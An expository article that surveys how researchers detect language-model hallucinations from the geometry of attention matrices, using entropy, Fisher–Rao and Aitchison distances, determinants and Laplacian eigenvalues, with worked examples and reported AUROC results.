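# Detecting hallucination from the geometry of transformer attention

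## Attention matrices, hallucination and how a detector is scored

In research on language models, a hallucination is output that is factually wrong or unsupported by the text given to the model. Hallucinated answers can read as fluently as correct ones, so researchers have looked for signs of them inside the model. One place to look is attention, the part of the computation that passes information between words. Attention produces tables of weights, and a growing group of detectors treats these tables as geometric objects. The detectors measure how smooth, coherent or curved the pattern of weights is, and their designers test whether these measurements differ between right and wrong answers.

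### How a transformer produces attention weights

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Attention is therefore the only step where one token can affect another.

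Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, and each of these is a head. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query of *i* with the key of every token *j*, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, this is

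$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and *d_k* is the length of a key. Dot products tend to grow with *d_k*, so the formula divides them by √*d_k* to compensate. In each row, the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are never negative and sum to 1. The result *A* is the attention matrix of that head, and its row *i* shows how much token *i* draws on each token.

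The term *M* is the causal mask, which prevents each token from drawing on later ones, because the model has to predict each token from those before it. *M* is 0 where *j* ≤ *i* and minus infinity where *j* > *i*. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, every weight above the diagonal is 0, and the matrix is lower triangular.

A text of three tokens gives a matrix small enough to work through by hand. Later sections return to this one:

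| | weight on token 1 | weight on token 2 | weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| token 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first row is (1, 0, 0) in any causal model, because the first token can attend only to itself. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 would produce the weights shown in the last row, because their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10. The head's output for token 3 is 0.7 times the value of token 1, plus 0.2 times the value of token 2, plus 0.1 times the value of token 3.

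The columns sum to 2.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the first token receives most of the attention. Real models show the same pattern, often far more strongly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, use the term attention sink for a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention but carries little information. They cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that each row must sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token is the natural place for it because the mask lets every later token attend to it.

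Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention matrices for every text. The 70B version produces 5,120. Anyone who builds a detector has to choose among these matrices or combine them.

### What counts as an error

Hallucination detectors may be designed to catch different kinds of error. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) study factual errors. They treat a question as a set of constraints and count an answer as wrong if it fails any of them. If the question asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939, an answer can fail on the author, the date or both.

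*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Its method is meant to detect answers that the documents do not support. These answers are not always false, since a summary can add a true fact that is missing from its source. A summary can also be supported but wrong if it faithfully repeats a false statement.

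A reasoning step is faulty if it does not follow from what came before it, even if the solution's final answer is right. Agents, which are models that act through external software, can also make wrong tool calls. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) counts a call as hallucinated if it would pass a basic format check but is wrong in substance, for example with an invented function name or an incorrect parameter value.

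Researchers also label errors in different ways, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used exact match for questions with a single correct answer, which can mark a correct answer as an error if its wording is unexpected. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort answers into hallucinations, non-hallucinations and unclear cases such as refusals.

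### How to score a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and the usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. For example, if a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value far below 0.5 is also informative, because it means that low scores signal errors. Reversing the sign of the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.17 into 0.83. A measure's polarity is whether high or low values signal an error.

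AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but using a detector to flag answers does. With a cut-off at 0.3, the detector above flags all three bad answers and one good one. Its recall, the share of bad answers that it catches, is 100%, and its precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, is 75%. Recall means little on its own because a detector that flags everything also reaches 100%. AUROC doesn't reward flagging everything, but it doesn't show why the scores differ. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a measure that only tracks length will score well.

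Some detectors learn from labelled answers. They use a probe, a small classifier (often logistic regression) that predicts from signals inside the model whether an answer is wrong. Others apply a fixed formula and are called training-free. A comparison by Binkowski and colleagues shows how much training can matter. AttentionScore, an earlier training-free method, computes the logarithm of the attention matrix's determinant for each head and sums the results over heads. On answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, this sum reached an AUROC of 0.532, barely above guessing. Logistic regression on the same quantity, with each head kept separate, reached 0.842. Perhaps the quantity rises in some heads and falls in others when the model errs, so that the changes cancel in the sum, but the comparison does not establish this.

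A probe needs labelled answers from the model in question, and it cannot run on a model with a different arrangement of layers and heads. Methods called "training-free" usually still need labels. Noël learns no parameters but uses held-out data to choose the metric, layer, polarity and threshold, which takes 50 to 100 examples for a new model or tool. Bazarova and colleagues use a small labelled set to select at most ten heads.

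### Attention to the question and factual accuracy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found an early link between attention and factual error. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts across ten datasets. The prompts asked for things like the birth year of a basketball player, the director of a film, or a word that starts with one given letter and ends with another. In a question about Michael Jordan's birth year, the constraint tokens are the tokens of his name.

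The researchers measured how much the constraint tokens contributed, through attention, to the last token before the answer. When they sorted the birth-year questions by this contribution, they found that accuracy rose with it. They note that the opposite result would also have seemed plausible beforehand.

They then built a probe, SAT Probe, which uses only attention weights. For every head in every layer it takes the largest weight that the last token places on any constraint token, and logistic regression combines these numbers into a prediction. They compared it with the model's confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, and with the popularity of the person or thing in question, which they estimated from the number of site links on its Wikidata page. A selection of their AUROC results:

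| Question and model | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year, 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Player's birth year, 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year, 70B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Film's director, 7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Person's mother tongue, 7B | 0.98 | 0.89 | not available |
| Person's citizenship, 7B | 0.71 | 0.51 | not available |

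Confidence, which requires no extra computation, matched or beat attention on most single-constraint questions, though attention was clearly better on mother tongue and citizenship. A predictor that used both did best in most settings, which suggests that attention carries some information that confidence lacks. For the 7B and 13B models, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted failure about as well as the weights from all layers on most datasets.

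Models are more accurate about famous people, and the attention weights alone predicted how popular a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. On football teams, the probe for the 70B model beat popularity as a predictor by only 0.01. Part of what SAT Probe picks up may therefore be how familiar a name is to the model. The method also requires someone to mark the constraint tokens first, which is easy in a template and harder in an ordinary conversation. The link between attention to the constraint and correct answers is a correlation. Some wrong answers came with plenty of attention to the constraint, and the researchers left to future work whether raising that attention would correct an answer.

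### Three ways to make attention geometric

SAT Probe uses individual attention weights. Later geometric measures use the shape of the whole attention pattern for the same question, which requires representing attention as a geometric object.

Each row of an attention matrix is a probability distribution, because its weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the three-token example, the rows (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are two points in a triangle whose corners are the three tokens. The Fisher–Rao distance, from statistics, measures how far apart two such points are.

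Most published detectors instead treat the matrix as a network, called the attention graph, with tokens as nodes and weights on the edges. They differ in how they build the graph. Binkowski and colleagues keep the direction of each edge. Noël removes direction by averaging the matrix with its mirror image, so the weight of 0.7 between tokens 3 and 1 becomes 0.35. Bazarova and colleagues turn a weight *w* into a distance 1 − *w*, so the same two tokens are 0.3 apart. *HalluZig* (2026) averages all the heads of a layer and keeps only the strongest edges.

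*Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) sets the attention weights aside and treats the vectors that attention outputs as points on a manifold, a space that may be curved. Its experiments use a finite-difference estimate, which the paper acknowledges is not an invariant Riemannian curvature. A Riemannian metric in the strict sense is a rule that defines lengths and angles at every point of a smooth space. Manifolds and spaces of distributions can have one, but graphs have only discrete analogues.

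Smoothness, coherence and curvature have no standard definitions in this research, so a claim that hallucinations are "less smooth" or "more curved" is hard to interpret without knowing the formula used. Noël calls a pattern smooth when tokens joined by strong attention have similar internal vectors. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that take images as input, calls attention smooth when neighbouring image patches receive similar weights, regardless of the internal vectors. In that paper, coherent attention fills one region of the image, and "high-curvature" attention changes sharply from patch to patch. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) uses curvature to mean a discrete Ricci curvature computed for individual edges of the attention graph.

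### Access to attention weights

All of the weight-based measures need the attention matrix or statistics computed from it, and both are often unavailable. Closed models return text through an interface without exposing their internal states, a limit that Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. The software that runs open models often doesn't store the matrix. For a text of 4,000 tokens, one matrix has 16 million entries, and the 1,024 matrices of Llama-2 7B would take up about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

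Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, showed how to compute exactly the same output without storing the whole attention matrix. Their program processes the matrix in small blocks. For each row it keeps a running maximum and a running sum, which are all the softmax needs, adds the block's contribution to the output, and discards the weights. The extra memory then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. In a test on GPT-2 medium, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and run time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

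Researchers can get an open model's attention weights by switching to a basic implementation that builds the full matrix, but this slows inference, as Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes a more efficient method for detectors that need only summary statistics. Its modified programs compute these statistics exactly without storing the matrix. Some of them add almost no computation, while others require a second pass.

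According to the same work, the detector need not be the model that wrote the answer. A small open model can read the supplied text and the answer, and its attention weights can be used instead, so the method can also be applied to answers from closed models. Those weights may help show whether the supplied text supports the answer, but they describe how the small model reads it and give no direct evidence of how the closed model produced it.

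## Attention rows as points in a curved space of probabilities

A single row is the simplest part of an attention matrix to treat geometrically. Each row is a probability distribution over tokens, so it is a point in the probability simplex, the set of all such distributions. The simplex is a line segment for two tokens, a triangle for three and a higher-dimensional version of the same shape for longer texts. The distance between two points on the simplex can be measured in several reasonable ways.

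Straight-line distance is the obvious way to compare two attention rows. Rows 2 and 3 of the three-token example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), are about 0.24 apart by this measure. But it treats a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 the same as a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, although the second doubles the weight.

### The Fisher–Rao distance

A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles in a smooth space, and the rule can vary from point to point. On a Mercator map, a centimetre near the pole covers fewer kilometres than a centimetre at the equator, and a Riemannian metric for the map would give the right conversion at each point. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of tiny steps along it, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

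The Fisher information metric does this for probability distributions. It makes a step long if random samples would easily reveal the change. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), a paper on training language models, sets out the form it takes for a finite list of outcomes, such as tokens. The squared length of a small step is

$$ds^2 = \sum_i \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}.$$

A change of 0.01 in a token's weight therefore adds 0.0002 to the squared length if the weight is 0.5, and fifty times as much if the weight is 0.01.

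A change of coordinates makes this metric easy to use. Replace each weight *p_i* with *u_i* = 2√*p_i*. A small change *dp_i* then changes *u_i* by *dp_i*/√*p_i*, so the squared length above becomes the sum of the *du_i*², which is ordinary length. Because the weights sum to 1, the squares of the *u_i* sum to 4. The rows now lie on a sphere of radius 2, in the part where no coordinate is negative. For three tokens, the triangle becomes one eighth of a sphere. The shortest path along a sphere is an arc, whose length is the radius times the angle, and this gives the Fisher–Rao distance:

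$$d_{FR}(p,q) = 2\arccos\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\right).$$

For rows 2 and 3, the sum is √0.42 + √0.08 + 0 ≈ 0.931. The arccosine of 0.931 is about 0.374, so the distance is about 0.75. The largest possible distance is π, for two rows that put weight on entirely different tokens.

About half of the 0.75 comes from token 3, which the causal mask blocks for row 2. If we keep only the two tokens available to both rows and rescale, the rows become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.78, 0.22), and the distance falls to 0.39. A detector that compared rows at different positions would have to either include tokens masked for only one row or drop them and rescale.

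*Aggregation Dispersion* (2026), which studies graph neural networks, relates this distance to the Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance is proportional to the straight-line distance between the same two points on the sphere, so it ranks pairs of rows in the same order as the distance along the sphere.

The sphere has a constant curvature of +1/4. This curvature is a property of the space of distributions and is the same for any row a model produces, so only the positions of the rows could separate right answers from wrong ones.

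The main argument for the Fisher metric is Chentsov's theorem. *Fisher–Rao Geodesic Attention* (Quiñelen Rojas and Contreras Torrejon, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric, up to scale, that is invariant under sufficient statistics, which are summaries that lose no information about which distribution produced the data. For example, suppose a tokenizer splits a word into two pieces, and two attention rows divide the word's weight between the pieces in the same ratio. The split changes the straight-line distance between the rows but not the Fisher–Rao distance.

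It is less clear that this property matters for attention. The theorem concerns distributions that generate samples, but an attention head uses its row to average the tokens' value vectors, not to sample a token. If two tokens have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other changes the row but not the head's output.

### Log-ratios and the Aitchison distance

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, argue for a different geometry, which the statistician John Aitchison developed for data such as the mineral composition of rocks. In such data only the ratios between parts carry information. The method takes the logarithm of each weight, subtracts the row's average logarithm, and measures ordinary distance between the results:

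$$d_A(p,q) = \lVert \mathrm{clr}(p) - \mathrm{clr}(q) \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{clr}(p)_i = \ln p_i - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \ln p_j,$$

where *D* is the number of tokens. On the two tokens that rows 2 and 3 can both see, the weights are in the ratio 1.5 to 1 in row 2 and 3.5 to 1 in row 3. With only two tokens the formula reduces to the difference between the logarithms of these ratios, divided by √2, which is about 0.60.

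Papamichalis and Ruane prove that five conditions force this distance, up to a constant factor:

- It is a metric in the ordinary sense: symmetric, zero only for identical rows, and never longer than a detour.
- It doesn't change if the same bias is added to a token's score in both rows before the softmax.
- Multiplying all the scores in both rows by a constant multiplies the distance by the size of that constant.
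- It obeys the parallelogram law, which relates the sides and diagonals of a parallelogram in flat geometry.
- It doesn't depend on the order of the tokens.

The main reason to prefer the Aitchison distance for attention is that the conditions on bias and scaling correspond to operations on the scores inside a transformer. The Fisher–Rao distance fails the bias condition. If a shared bias multiplies the ratio of the first token's weight to the second's by ten in both shortened rows, the Fisher–Rao distance drops from 0.39 to 0.17, while the Aitchison distance stays at 0.60.

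The Aitchison distance also separates the effect of an attention sink from the rest of the row, because its square is exactly the sum of two terms. The first depends on the sink's weight relative to the other tokens' weights. The second, the squared content distance, depends only on how the remaining weight is divided among those tokens. An analyst who wants to ignore the sink can use the content distance alone.

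Zeros are the main difficulty, since the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Papamichalis and Ruane handle masked tokens by comparing two rows only on the tokens that are unmasked in both, and they replace any remaining numerical zeros with one millionth. Replacing masked zeros with a small number too would be a mistake, because the distance would then depend mostly on the number chosen. In the three-token example, replacing row 2's masked zero with one millionth gives a distance of about 9.6, and replacing it with one hundred-thousandth gives about 7.8, while the real difference is 0.60. Fisher–Rao avoids this problem because it uses square roots, and the square root of 0 is 0.

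### When the two distances disagree

Fisher–Rao distance depends mostly on how much weight moves between tokens, and Aitchison distance on how much the ratios between weights change. The two can therefore rank pairs of rows differently when one pair differs in its heavy tokens and another in the ratios among its light ones. Attention sinks make this common because they leave every other token with little weight. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with three rows, where the first entry is the sink, A = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), B = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and C = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). A and B both split their non-sink weight 4 to 1, while C has the same sink weight as A but splits the rest 1 to 4.

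| | Fisher–Rao | Aitchison |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, whole rows | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| A to C, whole rows | 0.40 | 1.96 |
| A to B, sink removed | 0 | 0 |
| A to C, sink removed | 1.29 | 1.96 |

On whole rows, C is closer to A than B is under the Fisher–Rao distance, but B is closer under the Aitchison distance. Removing the sink reverses the Fisher–Rao ranking. The full Aitchison ranking would also reverse, putting C closer, if the sink's share in A and C rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Only the content distance is unaffected by the size of the sink.

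This also happens in real models. Papamichalis and Ruane took ten pretrained models and averaged each head's rows over many texts (or images, for the one vision model). For 50,000 triples of heads, they then checked which of two heads was closer to the third. Removing the sink changed the answer under the Fisher–Rao distance in 18% of triples for the vision model and 44% for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with the 50% expected if the answers were random.

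They also tested which measure best identifies heads that a model can do without. For each measure, they removed the 20% of heads rated most redundant and recorded perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity rose from 15.3 to 2,094 when they compared whole rows using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. It rose only to 70.5 when they removed the sink before applying the same measure, and to 63.6 with the content distance. On Llama-3.2-3B, Jensen–Shannon without the sink gave lower perplexity than the content distance (25.3 against 40.2). On the Pythia models, most of which have weaker sinks, keeping the sink worked best. Hellinger without the sink selected the same heads as Jensen–Shannon without the sink, so Fisher–Rao would too. In the Llama models, removing the sink mattered far more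 than the choice of distance. None of these experiments tested whether answers were correct.

### Detectors that measure how spread out a row is

Published detectors that treat rows as distributions mostly don't compare one row with another. They measure how far each row is from uniform attention, which gives every visible token the same weight. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a row over *T* tokens it is

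$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \text{uniform}) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1/T} = \ln T - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

*H* is the entropy, which is high when the weight is spread out. The divergence is about 0.02 for row 2 and 0.30 for row 3. KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it isn't a true distance, but for nearby distributions it is close to half the squared Fisher–Rao distance. Row 3 is 0.79 from uniform by Fisher–Rao, and half the square of that is 0.31, close to its divergence of 0.30.

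Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, averages this divergence over the tokens of an answer, which gives one number per head. A logistic probe then predicts whether the answer is correct. Its training penalises non-zero coefficients, so it ignores most heads. Van Dijk labelled answers by string matching, or by the final number for the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The AUROC scores are:

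| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (questions on supplied text) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA figures come from only 272 questions per run, fewer than the number of attention heads in any of the models. On TriviaQA, the result for Llama matches the 0.836 that Binkowski and colleagues reported for a more elaborate graph method, though the two studies labelled answers differently.

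Van Dijk places the signal in the middle layers, but the evidence is mixed. The middle third of the layers contained 54% of the heads the probe selected in Llama and 46% in Mistral, but in Qwen the middle and late thirds tied at 36%. Removing Llama's middle layers lowered the TriviaQA score only from 0.858 to 0.844, and removing the 50 most influential heads raised it to 0.872. Many heads evidently carry overlapping information. The evidence that the signal peaks on factual words is weaker still. Names made up 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence, but they were 67% of all words.

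The probe scored 0.767 on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, against 0.871 on the answer, so part of what it detects may be how hard the question is. Longer texts also raise the divergence through the ln *T* term, even if the head behaves the same way. Van Dijk checked this on TriviaQA, where answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.36, or 0.64 with the sign reversed, which is well below the probe's score but not negligible.

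In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) measure spread as 1 − Σ*p_i*², which needs no probe. It is 0.48 for row 2 and 0.46 for row 3. It equals the trace of the softmax's Jacobian, which describes how much the weights would change if the scores changed slightly. They hypothesize that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so a head whose weights still change easily suggests an answer with little support in the training data. To test this, they followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 through its training. The measure fell by 0.0035 more on questions the model had just learned than on other questions, a small but consistent difference.

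Averaged over all heads, the score reached a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. The best competing training-free score, from an earlier attention method, reached 0.685, and the entropy of the model's output probabilities reached 0.646. A trained probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.739 when tested on a different kind of question from those it was trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, output entropy did better than the score.

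### Polarity and the problem of the sink

Ostmeier and colleagues decide in advance to treat more widely spread attention as a sign of a higher chance of error. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* supports this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers, but reports almost no difference in most heads of Phi-4. Van Dijk's results point partly the other way, because wrong answers had more moments of extremely concentrated attention.

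In machine translation, concentrated attention is the warning sign of hallucination. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) introduced a score based on how far attention to the source sentence is from uniform. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) computed a version of this score in each of the six decoder layers of a German–English model, using the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much weight has to move and how many positions it travels. Attention in hallucinated translations was more concentrated on average (0.296 against 0.249) and moved around the source less from step to step.

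The AUROC for translations wholly detached from the source was 0.584 in the first layer, above 0.93 in the next four and 0.750 in the last. For partly detached translations, it never exceeded 0.672 and fell to 0.461 in the last layer. On summaries, the method reached only about 57% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a model can attend to the right words and still misstate them in its summary.

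Sinks may account for some of the disagreement over polarity. Papamichalis and Ruane show that a row's entropy is exactly

$$H(p) = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi),$$

where *s* is the sink's weight, *H_b*(*s*) is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else, and π is the rescaled distribution over the other tokens. A row can therefore look concentrated because its sink is strong, even if it spreads the rest of its weight evenly. The row (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) has an entropy of 0.23 and the row (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005) has 0.70, but without the sink the first is perfectly uniform and the second is almost entirely on one token. The detectors of van Dijk and of Ostmeier and colleagues use whole rows, so their scores mix the two effects. Reporting *s* and *H*(π) separately would show which of them changes when a model errs.

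### Finding the hallucinated words

Entropy can also help locate the wrong part of an answer. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) computes three numbers per head for each token of an answer. Outgoing entropy is the entropy of the token's row divided by the maximum possible entropy, which gives 0.97 for row 2 and 0.73 for row 3. Incoming entropy is computed from the token's column and measures how evenly other tokens attend to it. The third number is the average attention the token receives, adjusted because early tokens have more chances to receive attention. A small transformer uses these numbers from all heads in all layers to classify each token as hallucinated or not.

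Ogasa and Arase tested it on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 model answers in which annotators marked the unsupported spans. They ran Llama-3-8B over the answers, all written by other models, and compared their method with a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to find the spans directly. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Only about 3% to 5% of the tokens are hallucinated.

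| Task | Attention features | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Describing structured data | 55.3 | 50.4 |
| Summarisation | 42.7 | 41.6 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, the method again lost on question answering and won narrowly on the other two tasks. The two entropy features added only one or two points to the scores from average incoming attention alone, which were 54.2 on structured data and 40.5 on summaries. Ogasa and Arase don't break the results down by layer.

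### Whether any detector uses the Fisher–Rao distance

No published hallucination detector appears to use the Fisher–Rao distance between attention rows, but researchers have applied the distance to related problems. Quiñelen Rojas and Contreras Torrejon use it instead of the dot product to compute attention in a transformer, and Papamichalis and Ruane use it to compare heads. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, lists it among methods that use the model's output probabilities.

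The closest published method is probably one variant of *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), which detects hallucinations in answers based on supplied documents. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between each head's attention to the document and the average of all heads in the same layer. For nearby distributions, this is about 0.35 times the Fisher–Rao distance. A logistic probe then classifies windows of eight tokens, using labels from GPT-4o. In most of the datasets and models, heads differed more from their layer's average when the document supported the answer.

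With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.722 on news summaries, and one trained on summaries reached 0.853 on question answering. Summing each head's attention to the document gave 0.700 and 0.850 on the same tests, and Matys and colleagues recommend the sum as the default because it is faster and more stable across models. A Fisher–Rao version would probably perform much like the Jensen–Shannon one, though nobody seems to have tried it.

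## Eigenvalues and determinants of the attention graph

Entropy and the other row measures describe one token's attention at a time. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) summarised the whole attention matrix with its determinant, the factor by which a matrix scales volume. Its attention score divides the logarithm of the determinant by the number of tokens, *m*, and combines the heads of one layer. Binkowski and colleagues used this score as their untrained baseline.

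The causal mask makes the matrix triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\det A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln a_{jj}.$$

In the three-token example, the diagonal entries are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the determinant is 0.04 and the score is (ln 1 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.1)/3, or about −1.07.

The diagonal entry *a_jj* is the weight that token *j* places on itself, so the attention score is the average logarithm of self-attention. It doesn't depend on how the rest of the attention is distributed. For example, changing the last row from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) leaves the score at −1.07. Very small self-attention weights have a large effect. If token 3's weight on itself were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the score would fall to −2.61.

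Sriramanan and colleagues divide by *m* to remove the dependence on length, but this removes only part of it. A token late in a text can attend to more tokens, so the share of its attention that falls on itself tends to be smaller. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, that share is 1/*j* for token *j*, and the score is about −1.5 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.6 for one of 100.

### What the attention score detects

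Sriramanan and colleagues ran open models on existing passages in which human annotators had marked errors, and counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained any error. With Llama-2-7B, the attention score at layer 21 reached an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.532 for perplexity and 0.590 for INSIDE, a method that compares hidden states across several sampled answers. Computing the attention score for all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per passage, compared with about 98 seconds for INSIDE. The attention score's performance varied widely between layers.

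The attention score did worse on other data. It reached 0.542 on news summaries written by Llama-2-7B itself and 0.583 on those written by other models. When GPT-3 had inserted the errors, the entropy of the model's output probabilities did better than the attention score (0.770 against 0.696).

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested which kinds of error the score responds to. They wrote template answers such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", changed one property at a time, and had Llama-3.1-8B read the results. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, pooled over arithmetic, historical dates and word counting, and taken at the best layer:

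| Change to the answer | Attention score |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.60 |
| Hedged with a word such as "maybe" | 0.66 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 |
| Answers a different question | 0.96 |
| Repeated several times with conflicting numbers | 0.08 |

The score detected answers to a different question much better than it detected wrong answers to the question asked. Within a single subject, it detected wrong numbers better, with 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.75 on dates. The value of 0.08 means that self-contradicting answers almost always scored lower than correct ones. Length could explain both this and the result for truncated answers, because average self-attention tends to fall as a text grows. Repetition makes an answer longer, and truncation makes it shorter.

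Studies also disagree about whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues flag high scores as hallucinations, and Yeats and colleagues also associate higher scores with hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats a low score as the warning sign, on the grounds that high self-attention suggests a model is building on its previous inference. This argument is hard to reconcile with the formula, since the weight a token places on itself is unavailable for earlier steps.

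### From the Laplacian to the diagonal

LapEigvals, which Binkowski and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the graph Laplacian. For an undirected network, this is the matrix of node degrees minus the matrix of edge weights. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors that it doesn't turn, describe how the network is connected. The second-smallest, called the Fiedler value, is close to 0 when the network is nearly split in two.

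An attention graph is directed, so Binkowski and colleagues had to choose a definition of degree. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, which makes the row sums useless as a feature. They use the columns instead and define the degree of token *i* as the average weight it receives from the tokens that can attend to it, including itself. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$d_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}, \qquad L = D - A,$$

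where *D* has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (Strictly, they divide by the number of non-zero weights in the column, which is normally the same.) The columns of the three-token example sum to 2.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing by 3, 2 and 1 gives degrees of 0.77, 0.30 and 0.10, and the Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -0.23 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.60 & -0.10 & 0 \\ -0.70 & -0.20 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

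The eigenvalues of *L* are the numbers λ for which the determinant of *L* − λ*I* is 0, where *I* is the identity matrix. Since *L* − λ*I* is triangular, its determinant is the product of the terms *L_ii* − λ. That product is 0 exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_i = d_i - a_{ii}.$$

Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. In the example they are −0.23, −0.10 and 0. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because no other token can attend to it. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive because its self-attention is 1.

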